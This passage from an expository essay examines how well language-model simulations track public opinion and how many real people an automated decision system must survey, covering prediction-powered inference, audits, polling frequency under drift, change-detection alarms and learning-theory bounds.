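Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a more direct way to see whether it follows opinion. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) analysed predictions that language models made almost daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The models estimated what share of voters viewed each candidate favourably. All nine set-ups overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, which was 10 to 15 points above the polling average, and GPT-4o's was over 80%. Errors for Trump were smaller, and their direction depended on which poll the researchers used as ground truth. Many models repeated the same figure for Harris for days, and GPT-4o's figure for Trump never changed.

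Some of the set-ups could search the internet, which made their predictions change more often but did not make them consistently more accurate, so access to recent news is evidently not enough. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models' training data covered a decade of news about Trump, while Harris had entered the race only months before. The comparison with five polls shows that the level of the predictions was wrong, but it is a weaker test of whether they rose and fell with opinion.

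Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, had seven models reproduce a longer series of surveys of the specialists who watch organisations' computer networks for attacks. The surveys ran every year from 2017 to 2025, except in 2020. The researchers told each model which year to describe and ran it ten times. The models gave much the same answers on every run, but those answers did not follow the changes in the specialists' answers over the years. The models' answers also matched the surveys no worse for years after a model's training cutoff than for years before it.

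That last result is probably due to the predictions fitting poorly in every year, which left little accuracy to lose as the models aged, so it is weak evidence that models stay up to date. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two small versions of Llama, were old and had no internet access.

Newer models can make the opposite error and simulate a change of opinion that never happened. In 2017, a South Korean committee asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. It surveyed them before they received any information, after they studied the arguments, and after three days of deliberation. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with synthetic respondents in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. For each of six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, they created 498 respondents from the age, sex,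 province, occupation and party of real people in the committee's first survey. These respondents read short summaries of both sides, then debated in groups of six.

| Share who would resume building, among those who took a side | At the start | After reading | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| Lowest and highest of the six models | 29% and 89% | 34% and 63% | 31% and 49% |

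Support for resuming construction rose only slightly in the real panel. All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, and five of them moved in that direction after reading the summaries.

When Jang and colleagues let the respondents see only their own words, the final results were within 9 points of those from the debates, so debate was not the main cause of the gap between the models and the real panel. Missing information about the outcome was not the main cause either. When asked directly, all six models correctly stated that the panel had recommended resuming construction, but they gave different answers when they played its members. Giving the plant an invented name, so that the models could not connect it with the real case, brought none of them more than 2 points closer to the panel's result.

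The simulated sessions were much simpler than the real ones. They had no experts or moderators, and each simulated respondent was based on only five facts. More detailed simulations might do better. But a controller could not safely use simulations like these to predict what residents would think after a public debate, and giving the model more recent information would not solve the problem.

Some false movement is noise, which can make simulated respondents seem to change their minds about twice as often as real ones. Bang and colleagues reduced this noise by designing synthetic respondents with steadier opinions. With one language model, these respondents' repeated answers crossed from one side of the scale to the other 7.4% of the time, compared with 8.1% for people. A panel of them would show far fewer false changes of opinion, but it could still miss real ones.

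### Could a better model forecast the drift?

Most of these tests used a language model to role-play people. A more capable system might instead use the town's records to work out how residents had changed.

AI systems have become good forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared the ten best AI forecasters with ten professional human forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. A forecaster this good would be unlikely to put Trump's approval at 46% in April 2026, if only because it could start from January's poll. Pew's twins therefore show what happens when a model simulates people from old data, not how well the best systems could predict a poll.

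In *Debiasing International Attitudes*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 50 simulated Americans real articles about China, year by year from 2005 to 2025. Each one saw 50 headlines a year, chose five articles to read and updated its opinion. With GPT-4o, the group's view of China worsened at about the same rate as the American public's, but it was much too negative throughout, with an average error of 28.9%. Adding a second model to point out weaknesses in each article cut the error to 14.3%. Qwen3-14b, the other model tested, had larger errors.

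This supports the objection less than it seems to. The simulated Americans mostly missed the occasions when real opinion of China improved. Reading the news made them more negative, and real opinion mostly fell, so they would have matched much of the trend without responding correctly to any particular event. The simulation also reconstructed past opinion, so the language model's training data may have included reports of the polls it was meant to reproduce.

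Testing on an election that has not yet happened rules that out. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes such a test in 14 states. The polling company created 1,000 synthetic voters per state, used GPT-6-sol to estimate how they would vote, and froze the estimates five weeks before election day. Their typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The synthetic voters picked 9 of the 14 winners and the polls picked 10. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from this result, but the gap it reports is modest.

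However, the synthetic voters' accuracy depended partly on a survey of real people from the same year, because Verasight had adjusted them to match the 2024 election and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. They were least accurate for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. These people have no firm party loyalty or recent vote that a model could use to predict their next vote.

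Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence against the objection in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*. They used a study that interviewed the same Americans six times between 1986 and 2019, and had 35 language models predict each person's 2019 answers from their earlier ones. The previous interviews were in 2011, so the models had to predict eight years ahead. The best model, Yi 1.5 34B, was right 65% of the time.

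Ziems and colleagues then estimated what larger models would achieve. They worked with the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the true answer a low probability. Yi's loss was 0.9. By their estimate, gaining 5 points of accuracy would require the loss to fall by 0.36, and that would take more than 1,000 times as much computing power. Even if the loss fell all the way to zero, accuracy would be limited:

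65% + (0.9 / 0.36) × 5 points = 77.5%

This is roughly the 77% they give as an upper limit. But that limit depends on extending a straight line further than it can go. A model with zero loss would give every true answer a probability of 100%, so it would always be right. Noise in people's answers will keep any model from reaching that point, and the real ceiling is unknown.

A bigger limitation is that the study covered only base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. Ziems and colleagues say their results should not be expected to predict the performance of frontier reasoning models or models that can look things up, which are the systems the objection is about. The study does show that making language models bigger only slowly improves their predictions of how particular people will change. The same models'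 predictions of opinion surveys improved faster with size, at least for populations that appear often in English text on the web.

The objection therefore partly holds. Nobody has shown that the strongest AI systems cannot forecast drift, and their record on other questions suggests that they would predict better than a static model. They would probably be more accurate about the share of a town's residents who hold a view than about individual residents, and more accurate on familiar issues than on new ones.

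### Confirming a forecast

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* calls digital twins "predictions, not measurements of public opinion". Even an excellent forecast from a much better system would be a prediction of what people want, not a measurement of it.

Suppose three forecasters study the town's records. The first considers only deaths and arrivals, and estimates that support for late buses has fallen from 60% to 52%. The second also accounts for the closure of the factory that ran a night shift, and estimates 40%. The third expects the new families' teenagers to want a way home at night, and estimates 55%. All three forecasts fit the records. The second is right, but the engineers can learn this only by asking residents or offering them the choice.

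A good track record would help the controller decide which forecaster to believe, but building one requires comparing past forecasts with what happened. AI systems could match professionals in 2026 because anyone could look up the answers to the questions in those contests afterwards. Elections also provide answers without the forecaster having to collect them, but residents don't vote on library hours, so the controller has to ask them. If it stopped asking because its forecasts had been accurate, it could no longer tell when they became inaccurate.

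## How many people must be asked

The engineers need to survey only about 1,070 randomly chosen residents to estimate, within 3 percentage points, the share of the town that wants late buses. They would need almost exactly the same number for a continent.

### A town and a continent

The margin of error of a random sample is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of people who hold a view and n is the number of answers. With the factor 1.96, about 95 samples in 100 fall within the margin of the true share. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, and in that case 1,067 answers give a margin of 3 percentage points.

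The number of people who must be asked doesn't depend on the size of the population, unless the sample includes a large share of it. A sample is misleading when it happens to include too many people of one opinion. If 40% of a population wants buses to run later at night, each person picked at random has a 40% chance of wanting this. That is true for a town or a continent, so a random sample of a thousand is equally likely to be unrepresentative in either. When the sample includes a large share of the population, the risk is lower because few people are left whose views are unknown.

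| Population | Answers that give a margin of 3 points |
|---|---|
| 200 | 169 |
| 2,000 | 696 |
| 20,000 | 1,013 |
| 1 million | 1,066 |
| 500 million | 1,067 |

The burden on each person does depend on population. If the controller needs a fresh sample for each of 100 questions a year, residents of a town of 20,000 would each have to answer about five questions a year on average. In a country of 300 million, about one person in 2,800 would have to answer one question that year.

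Halving the margin of error takes four times as many answers, so the number of people to ask depends on how much precision the decision needs. The town's model predicts 60% support for late buses when the true figure is 40%, and 100 answers, with a margin of about 10 points, would almost certainly reveal an error that large. If opinion were split 51% to 49%, identifying the majority would take a margin of 1 point, which requires answers from about 6,500 residents. That is seldom worth the trouble, because in a near tie either choice suits about half the town.

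### Groups, rare views and refusals

The required number rises quickly when the engineers want to know about parts of the population. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) gives a margin of 1.8 points for all 5,511 adults in the survey. For the 880 Hispanic adults it is 4.7 points, for the 229 men under 30 it is 8.0, and for the 230 Asian adults it is 8.5. (The simple formula would give 1.3 points for the whole sample. Real surveys reach some kinds of people more easily than others and have to count some answers more heavily than others, so Pew's 5,511 answers are about as precise as 3,000 from an ideal random sample.)

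If the controller sets a separate timetable for each of ten neighbourhoods of 2,000 people, a margin of 3 points in each requires 696 answers per neighbourhood, or about 7,000 in total, which is more than a third of the town. For a decision that affects only the 200 residents with a relative in the care home, the engineers would need answers from 169 of them and may as well ask them all. A random sample of 1,067 from the whole town would include about 11 of these residents.

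Rare views cause a similar problem. If 1% of a sample of 1,067 hold a view, the true share is probably between 0.4% and 1.6%, or 80 to 320 of the town's residents. And if 20 residents can't board the buses because of a high step, there is about a one in three chance that the sample includes none of them.

Refusals are a worse problem, because collecting more answers doesn't reduce the error they cause. Suppose 40% of residents want late buses, but many of them work at night, and only 10% of those who want the buses reply to surveys, compared with 20% of everyone else. If the engineers write to all 20,000 residents, they get replies from 800 people who want the buses and 2,400 who don't. The survey puts support at 25% with an apparent margin of error of 1.5 points, but that estimate is 15 points too low.

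If night work explains the whole difference, and the engineers know who works at night, they can give those residents' answers more weight and recover the 40%. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) simulated a correction that combines this weighting with a model's predictions. When refusal depended only on known characteristics, the average error stayed below 0.03 if they had correctly modelled either who responds or how people answer. When refusal depended on the missing answer itself, the average error was about 0.23, and intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it at most 0.2% of the time. The correction also needs a record of everyone invited, including those who never replied.

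### How many people a model is worth

Using a model instead of a sample avoids refusals, and the model can produce an answer for every resident in even the smallest group. *Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) compared models with samples. Six language models answered 15 questions from the World Values Survey, on living standards, the economy and democracy, in the role of people from Argentina, Britain, China and the United States. The researchers then drew people at random from the real survey and checked whether their average answer or the model's was closer to the full survey's average.

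| People drawn at random | How often they were closer than the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% |
| 16 | over 86% |
| 128 | 97.6% |

A single survey respondent predicted the average answer nearly as well as a language model did, even though one person's answer can fall at either end of the scale. The comparison slightly favours people, because they came from the same survey that supplied the true average and would share any flaw in it. It also measures only how often people were closer to the average, not how much closer they were.

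*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) arrives at a higher number by estimating how many real people's answers would be as reliable a guide as a model's. The best of the eight models tested, GPT-4o, was worth about 58 people on opinion questions that Pew had asked Americans. A random sample of that size gives a margin of error of 13 points on a yes-or-no question. Every model was worth about 20 people or fewer at predicting how many pupils would get a maths question right. Stronger models may be worth more, but generating more answers from the same model won't help. If its answers run 10 points too high, the average of a million of them will also be 10 points too high, even though the calculated margin of error will be tiny.

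A more optimistic theoretical result comes from Yang (2026), who proves in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* that a well-calibrated language model can predict average responses with the lowest error any method could achieve. Yang's procedure includes a test against human answers, and the proof assumes that the training data represent the population. Drift breaks that assumption, so the proof would not cover the town's model after the factory closed.

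A good result on one set of questions doesn't guarantee a good result on the next. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Hullman's team therefore distinguishes between two approaches. Some researchers test a model once and then trust it on related questions, while others collect some human answers each time and use them to correct the model, which is the only approach of the two that comes with a statistical guarantee.

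### Rectification, step by step

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this correction for machine-learning models in general. For averages, it is a method that survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator:

1. The model predicts an answer for every resident, and the engineers average the predictions.
2. The engineers ask a random sample of residents.
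3. For each person in the sample, they subtract the prediction from the real answer. The average of these differences is the model's average error.
4. They add the average error to the average prediction from step 1.

Suppose the model predicts that 60% of the 20,000 residents want late buses, and the engineers ask 500 of them:

| | Chose buses | Chose the library | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted buses | 170 | 135 | 305 |
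| Model predicted the library | 40 | 155 | 195 |
| Total | 210 | 290 | 500 |

In the sample, the model predicted 61% for buses and the real figure was 42%. Its average error was 42 − 61 = −19 points, so the rectified estimate for the town is 60 − 19 = 41%.

The sample alone would have given 42%. It happened to contain 61% predicted bus supporters, compared with 60% in the town, and correcting for this makes the rectified figure a point lower.

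Bias in the model does not bias the result. If the model had overstated support by another 10 points everywhere, steps 1 and 3 would both have changed by 10 points, and the changes would have cancelled out. But this works only if the sample is random and comes from the population the engineers want to know about. The predictions must also be independent of the sampled answers, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. A model trained on those 500 answers would look more accurate in the sample than it is in the rest of the town.

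A rectified estimate can still be less precise than the sample alone. Its margin of error depends on how much the model's errors vary from person to person, and here the errors vary more than the answers do (variances of 0.314 and 0.244). The margin is 4.9 points with the model and 4.3 without it, so the engineers would have done better to use the sample alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

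estimate = average answer in sample + λ × (average prediction for everyone − average prediction in sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the model and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The engineers can calculate the best weight from the sample. In the example it is 0.35, so the estimate becomes 42 + 0.35 × (60 − 61) = 41.65%, with a margin of 4.1 points. With the best weight, a poor model doesn't improve the estimate but makes it essentially no worse.

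### What the model saves

The saving follows from the formula for the weighted estimate. Let Y be a person's answer and f the model's prediction of it. If predictions are so plentiful that their average for the population is known exactly, the only uncertainty comes from the n people in the sample:

variance = [Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ² Var(f)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, f) / Var(f). Putting that weight back into the formula, and writing ρ for the correlation between answers and predictions, gives:

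variance = Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²) / n

Without the model, the variance would be Var(Y) / n. So n answers with the model are as precise as n / (1 − ρ²) answers without it. This larger number is the effective sample size. In the example, ρ is 0.35, so the 500 answers have an effective sample size of about 570.

| Correlation between prediction and answer | Effective sample size, as a multiple of the real one | People needed to match 1,067 without a model |
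|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 800 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 544 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 203 |

The relevant correlation is the one across people on a single question, which averaged about 0.2 for digital twins in Peng and colleagues' studies. A model with that correlation would spare the engineers 43 of 1,067 interviews. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a guide for researchers who use language models to grade other AI systems' work, advises against using a model whose squared correlation with people is below 0.2. A model at that threshold has a correlation of about 0.45 and would raise the effective sample size by a quarter.

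Having a model rate more items reduces the number of human ratings a study needs, but only down to a limit set by how well the model's ratings correlate with people's. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, considers a study that would need 200 human ratings without a model. With a squared correlation of 0.7, it needs 100 human ratings if the model rates 400 items and 65 if the model rates 2,000. It needs at least 60 however many items the model rates.

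Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried rectification on three questions from American surveys: how many calories people had eaten in a day, whether they lived better than their parents had at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. They generated synthetic answers in four ways, using small language models, and corrected each set with 100 human answers. These are the averages over the three questions:

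| Method | Bias, as a share of the true value | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| No language model (the previous day's food, or random answers) | 24% | – |
| Language models, uncorrected | 35–86% | – |
| Rectified, with a weight of 1 | 7–19% | −43% to −32% |
| Rectified, with the best weight | 3–5% | +1% to +7% |

Krsteski and colleagues summarise this as a fall in bias from 24–86% to below 5%, although one of the four methods ended at 5.35%. The largest gain in effective sample size on any one question was 14%, for calories. At best, then, 100 people with the model gave an estimate as precise as 114 people would have given without it, and the 100 alone would have been nearly as accurate. The best weights on the model's answers averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimates were based mostly on the people's answers.

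A correction for the whole population can also make the estimate for one group worse. On the calorie question, one correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. The estimates for the other five groups the researchers checked all improved. To be sure of each group's estimate, the engineers would have to sample and correct each group separately, so the arithmetic of the ten neighbourhoods would apply again. Rectification also changes only the total, not the model's prediction for any particular resident.

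### Asking where the model knows least

A controller with many questions can save more by moving people between them. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) define a question's rectification difficulty, A, as the variance that remains after the best possible use of the model. When the best weight lies between 0 and 1, A equals Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²).

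Difficulty is different from inaccuracy. A model that rates every resident's enthusiasm for buses exactly 20 points too high is inaccurate, but a few residents' answers are enough to correct it. A model that predicts the town's true average for everyone gets the total right but leaves the difficulty as high as it would be without a model.

If all questions matter equally and cost the same to ask, the best plan is to collect answers in proportion to √A. Suppose the engineers can afford 1,000 answers to two questions on which residents' opinions vary equally. The model's correlation with people is 0.9 on the first and 0.2 on the second:

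√0.19 : √0.96 = 0.44 : 0.98

The first question should get about 308 answers and the second about 692. The combined squared error of the two estimates is then 13% smaller than with an even split.

The engineers don't know how hard each question is before they ask anyone, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan predicted this from the wording of questions in earlier surveys. They tested the method on the Twin-2K-500 data and on a large American election survey from 2024. Compared with asking the same number of people each question and using no model, it reduced squared error by 11.4% and 10.5%, equivalent to saving about one respondent in ten. Most of the reduction came from assigning more people to the harder questions. Rectification with equal numbers reduced the error by only 3.6% and 1.5%, and the best weight on the model was zero for 26 of the 68 questions in the first dataset and 40 of the 133 in the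 second. The predictions came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models might save more respondents.

The same principle applies within a question, where engineers can ask more people in the groups that the model predicts badly. The savings are also modest. In Kim's calculations with two groups, they reached at most 12.9%, when the squared correlation was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other.

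### Auditing decisions

Rectification estimates an average, so a controller that decides individual cases, such as who gets which place in the care home, also needs a check on how often it is wrong. The engineers can pick past decisions at random and ask the people affected whether each was right for them.

If the error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks of decisions is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1% and 300 checks, this is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So if 300 checks turn up no errors, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 checks with no errors. The 95% upper limit on the error rate after n checks with no errors is about 3/n.

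An audit that finds errors can still support the same claim if the engineers run more checks, about 470 for one error and about 630 for two. They have to choose the number of checks, and the number of errors they will accept, before they start. If they instead repeated a 300-check audit until one found no errors, a controller with an error rate of 1% would have a 63% chance of passing within 20 attempts.

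The rule assumes that the checks are random and independent, that people answer when asked, and that their answers reveal the errors. The last assumption is demanding because people's answers are noisy. If residents gave the wrong answer by accident 5% of the time, a controller that never made a mistake would have about a one in five million chance of passing 300 checks without an apparent error. The rule therefore suits mistakes that people can recognise reliably, such as moving someone into a care home when they had asked to stay in their own house. For close calls between buses and the library, the engineers would do better to estimate the town's share and its margin.

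A clean audit also applies only to the mix of decisions that the engineers sampled. Suppose 99% of the controller's decisions are about bus passes and 1% are about care-home places. Three hundred random checks will include about three care-home decisions. The controller could get half of all care-home decisions wrong and still pass the audit 22% of the time, because its overall error rate would be only 0.5%. To make the 1% claim about care homes, the engineers need 300 checks on care-home decisions alone. Even then, they will not have measured how much harm each error did.

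The same limit applies to time. If the engineers audit March's decisions and the factory closes in April, they need new checks, because the 300 clean ones cover only decisions made while the town still had a night shift.

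## How often people must be asked

The faster opinion moves, the sooner the engineers need new checks. The simplest useful assumption is that opinion follows a random walk, in which support for late buses rises or falls each month by a random amount, independent of earlier movements. Election forecasters still use this assumption, as in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025). *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) shows that a random-walk model can recover the right pattern even when opinion is actually constant or moving in a straight line.

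### Drift against sampling error

Let q be the variance that drift adds each month and r the sampling variance of one poll. Suppose the engineers poll every month, and let M be the variance of their error just before a poll and P the variance just after.

- A month of drift increases it: M = P + q
- A poll reduces it, because the engineers combine the new result with their old estimate and give more weight to the more precise of the two: P = Mr / (M + r)

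After enough months, each poll removes exactly as much variance as a month of drift adds, and M stops changing. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

M² − qM − qr = 0

M = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

P = M − q

*Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) gives the same steady state, measured in units of the sampling variance.

Suppose q is 1 squared point, so that support typically moves by about 1 point a month. When opinion is fairly evenly split, a poll of n people has a sampling variance of about 2,500/n squared points, or 2.5 for 1,000 people. Then M is (1 + √11)/2, or 2.16, and P is 1.16. The typical errors are the square roots of these, 1.5 points before each poll and 1.1 after. (A 95% margin of error is about twice the typical error.)

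| People asked each month | Error of one poll alone | Error after each poll | Error just before the next | Weight on the newest poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 46% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 18% |
| Nobody, for five years | – | – | 7.7 | – |

The last row assumes that the engineers started with the exact figure. Its error is √60 points, because 60 months of drift add 60 squared points.

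With 100 people a month, the engineers move their estimate only 18% of the way towards each new result. Tomašev and colleagues' simulated assistants follow the same rule, but here the speed of drift and the size of the polls determine the fraction. When new polls are this small, old ones are still useful, and combining them makes the running estimate as accurate as a single poll of about 550 people. Asking ten times as many people each month therefore only halves the error.

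A q of 1 is low for national politics. Donald Trump's approval rating fell by 10 points in about a year and then by 3 points in three months, which suggests a q of roughly 8 and then 3. 50+1's *Making polling averages react to campaign events* (2026) describes a polling average that usually allows for steps of about 0.3 points a day, which would add up to a q of about 5 if the steps were independent. Library hours get less news coverage, and opinions about them probably change more slowly.

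### One large poll or many small ones

The engineers may have a fixed budget of 1,000 interviews a year. With q still at 1 a month, they can spend it in several ways:

| Schedule | Error just after a poll | Error just before the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people once a year | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 250 people every three months | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| About 83 people a month | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| About 19 people a week | 2.3 | 2.4 |

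Monthly polling is better for a controller that makes decisions all year, and polling more often than that gains almost nothing. But if the town sets its timetable once a year, the engineers should save all the interviews for the week before.

Small polls are useful only if engineers combine them. In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005), Jackman calculated that two separate polls would need about 65,000 people each to have a 95% chance of detecting a 1-point change. He combined 66 polls from the 2004 Australian election campaign, modeling voter support as a daily random walk. In the second-last week, each daily estimate was about as precise as a new poll of 3,000 people.

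More polling did not remove the pollsters' biases. Two of the five companies understated support for the governing Coalition by about 5 and 6 points on average. Jackman could measure these biases only because he could compare the polls with the eventual election result. If the town's questionnaire overstates support for late buses by 5 points, monthly polls will track changes in support correctly but stay 5 points too high.

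### Opinion that returns to an average

A random walk can wander a long way, although a percentage has to stay between 0 and 100. Opinion may instead return to a long-run average. Suppose that each month it moves a tenth of the way back and also receives a random push with a variance of 1. Its distance from the average then has a variance of:

1 / (1 − 0.9²) = 5.3 squared points

If the engineers know the average, they can predict it every month, never ask anyone again, and have a typical error of only 2.3 points. Asking 100 people a month would reduce this to about 1.7 after each poll, and asking 1,000 would reduce it to 1.0. (*Bayesian information engine that optimally exploits noisy measurements* (2022) derives the matching equation for a physical position tracked through noisy measurements.)

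This fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that most people's answers vary around a settled disposition. It is less convincing for a town over decades, because newcomers gradually change the average.

### Change that settles

Drift could also slow down and stop. If the variance of each month's movement is 10% smaller than the last, starting from 1 squared point, all future movements add up to a variance of 10 squared points, and the typical error from never asking stays below 3.2 points. Once opinion has stopped moving, every new poll measures the same number. Asking 100 people a month for five years would then provide 6,000 answers, with a typical error of 0.65 points, and the engineers could reasonably stop asking.

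*PEARL* tests a learning method under this kind of drift. It uses real ratings of chatbot responses from 1,500 people but simulates the drift by reversing some people's ratings. In one test, the preferences of 75% of the users changed gradually over the first three of ten rounds and then stopped changing. The method's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.65 to 0.59 by the fifth round and recovered to 0.64 by the tenth. A simpler method that also kept learning, but always chose the response it currently rated highest, recovered only to 0.61. The models needed several more rounds of feedback to catch up after people's preferences had settled.

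A model that stopped learning did much worse in the tests with sudden reversals. When half of the users reversed their ratings, it scored 0.54, the same as choosing at random. When 75% did, it scored 0.48, because it kept choosing what most users now disliked. *PEARL* also proves that the total loss of a model that has stopped learning grows in proportion to time after such a reversal. When nobody changed, the adaptive method scored 0.681, almost the same as the simpler method's 0.684. But users rated every response it chose, so the study offers little guidance for cases where each rating costs money.

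### Sudden shifts and alarms

Estimates from regularly scheduled polls adjust slowly to a sudden change in preferences. If the factory's closure immediately cut support for late buses by 20 points, engineers who polled 100 people a month and gave each new poll a weight of 18% would still overestimate support by 6 points after six polls.

50+1's polling average was slow to reflect a sudden change in California's 2026 primary for governor. Eric Swalwell suspended his campaign on 13 April, and new polls put his support in the low single digits. More than two weeks later, the average still had him at 11.8%, because the model treated such a large fall as unlikely and still gave weight to old polls. 50+1 now flags shocks in the model. After a shock, the model allows changes in support ten times as large as usual, returning to normal over about two weeks, and relies mainly on polls taken since the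 event. With these changes, its estimate for Swalwell fell to 3.2%.

That works for events that someone notices. For the others, the engineers need an alarm that responds to the answers themselves. A standard one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small surprises until they are too large to blame on chance. Suppose the model predicts 60% support and the engineers poll 100 people a month, with a typical sampling error of 5 points:

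1. Each month, they subtract the poll result from 60.
2. They subtract a further 2.5 points, so that ordinary noise does not accumulate.
3. They add the result to a running total, which they reset to zero if it becomes negative.
4. If the total reaches 20, they investigate.

If true support has fallen to 55%, the first six polls might look like this:

| Month | Poll | Added to the total | Running total |
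|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 52% | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 57% | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 51% | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 54% | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 53% | 4.5 | 22.0: alarm |

No single poll was more than 9 points from the prediction, which is within the margin of error for a poll of 100 people. A second running total can detect a rise in support.

The threshold involves a trade-off, as *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains: a higher one causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real shift. These are approximate averages for monthly polls of 100 people, with totals running in both directions:

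| When the alarm sounds | Time between false alarms | Delay for a 5-point shift | Delay for a 20-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reaches 20 | 14 years | 8 months | 2 months |
| Total reaches 25 | 39 years | 10 months | 2 months |
| One poll is 15 points out | 31 years | 44 months | 1 month |

*Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes the statistician Gary Lorden's 1971 proof that, when false alarms are rare, essentially no other method has a shorter worst-case average delay for the same false-alarm rate. The proof applies to an abrupt change between two known patterns. Under slow drift, a total that compares polls with a fixed prediction will also eventually set off the alarm, which may be what the engineers want.

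Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply rectification to each round of checks to build a different alarm. It sounds when there is enough evidence that the average error since the start exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever having a false alarm stays below a limit the user sets, however poor the model's predictions are.

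But an average over the whole period responds slowly to a change that follows a long run of few errors. If the controller's error rate is 10% for five years and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 20 months to reach 15%. After only one good year, it takes four months. The engineers could restart the average at intervals, but this would create more chances for a false alarm.

### What learning theory proves

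The polling formulas assume that drift follows a particular random pattern. Learning theorists study what guarantees are possible for a learner when the rate of drift is limited but the drift may otherwise take any form. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, study a learner that predicts one case after another, such as which service each resident would choose. The true rule connecting residents to choices can change after every case, but the new rule may disagree with the old one on at most a share Δ of cases. The complexity of the set of possible rules is d, the largest number of cases that those rules can label in every possible way.

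The learner has to decide how many recent answers, m, to learn from. With too few, it cannot identify the rule, which causes an error of roughly d/m. With too many, the older answers reflect a rule that has since changed, which causes an error of roughly mΔ. The total is smallest when the two are equal:

m = √(d/Δ)

error ≈ 2√(dΔ)

If d is 5 and Δ is 0.0005, the learner should use the last 100 answers, and each source of error contributes about 5%. This calculation leaves out the constants and logarithms in the exact results, so the numbers only illustrate how the quantities relate. Earlier work had shown that, for some common types of rule, no method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(dΔ).

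The learner needs to ask only about cases where the rules it still considers plausible give different answers. For rules that divide evenly spread cases along a straight boundary, Hanneke and colleagues prove that the number of questions per case is also on the order of √(dΔ), or about 5 in 100 in the example. Drift that is four times slower halves both the error and the number of questions. A sudden and complete change of rule causes roughly another √(d/Δ) mistakes, or 100 in the example.

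Hanneke and colleagues also show that, for straight boundaries in two dimensions and many other rules, a learner can guarantee that mistakes become vanishingly rare only if the average drift per case shrinks towards zero. This holds even if the learner sees every answer, because each answer arrives after the prediction and the rule may have moved again before the next one.

These proofs assume that answers contain no noise, that cases always come from the same population, and that the learner does not affect the drift. All three assumptions could be false in the town.

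Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, study a decision-maker who receives noisy feedback after each of T decisions. The losses from the options can change gradually or suddenly, but only by a limited total amount, V, which they call a variation budget. They compare the decision-maker's results with those of someone who always knows the best current choice.

Some methods can shrink the average extra loss towards zero as T grows if V grows more slowly than T, but none can if V grows in proportion to T. In one favourable case, where losses rise steeply on either side of the best choice and feedback indicates which way to move, the lowest average extra loss a method can guarantee is of the order of √(V/T). Making four times as many decisions halves this amount if V is fixed. If opinion keeps changing at the same rate, V/T stays constant and so does the amount.

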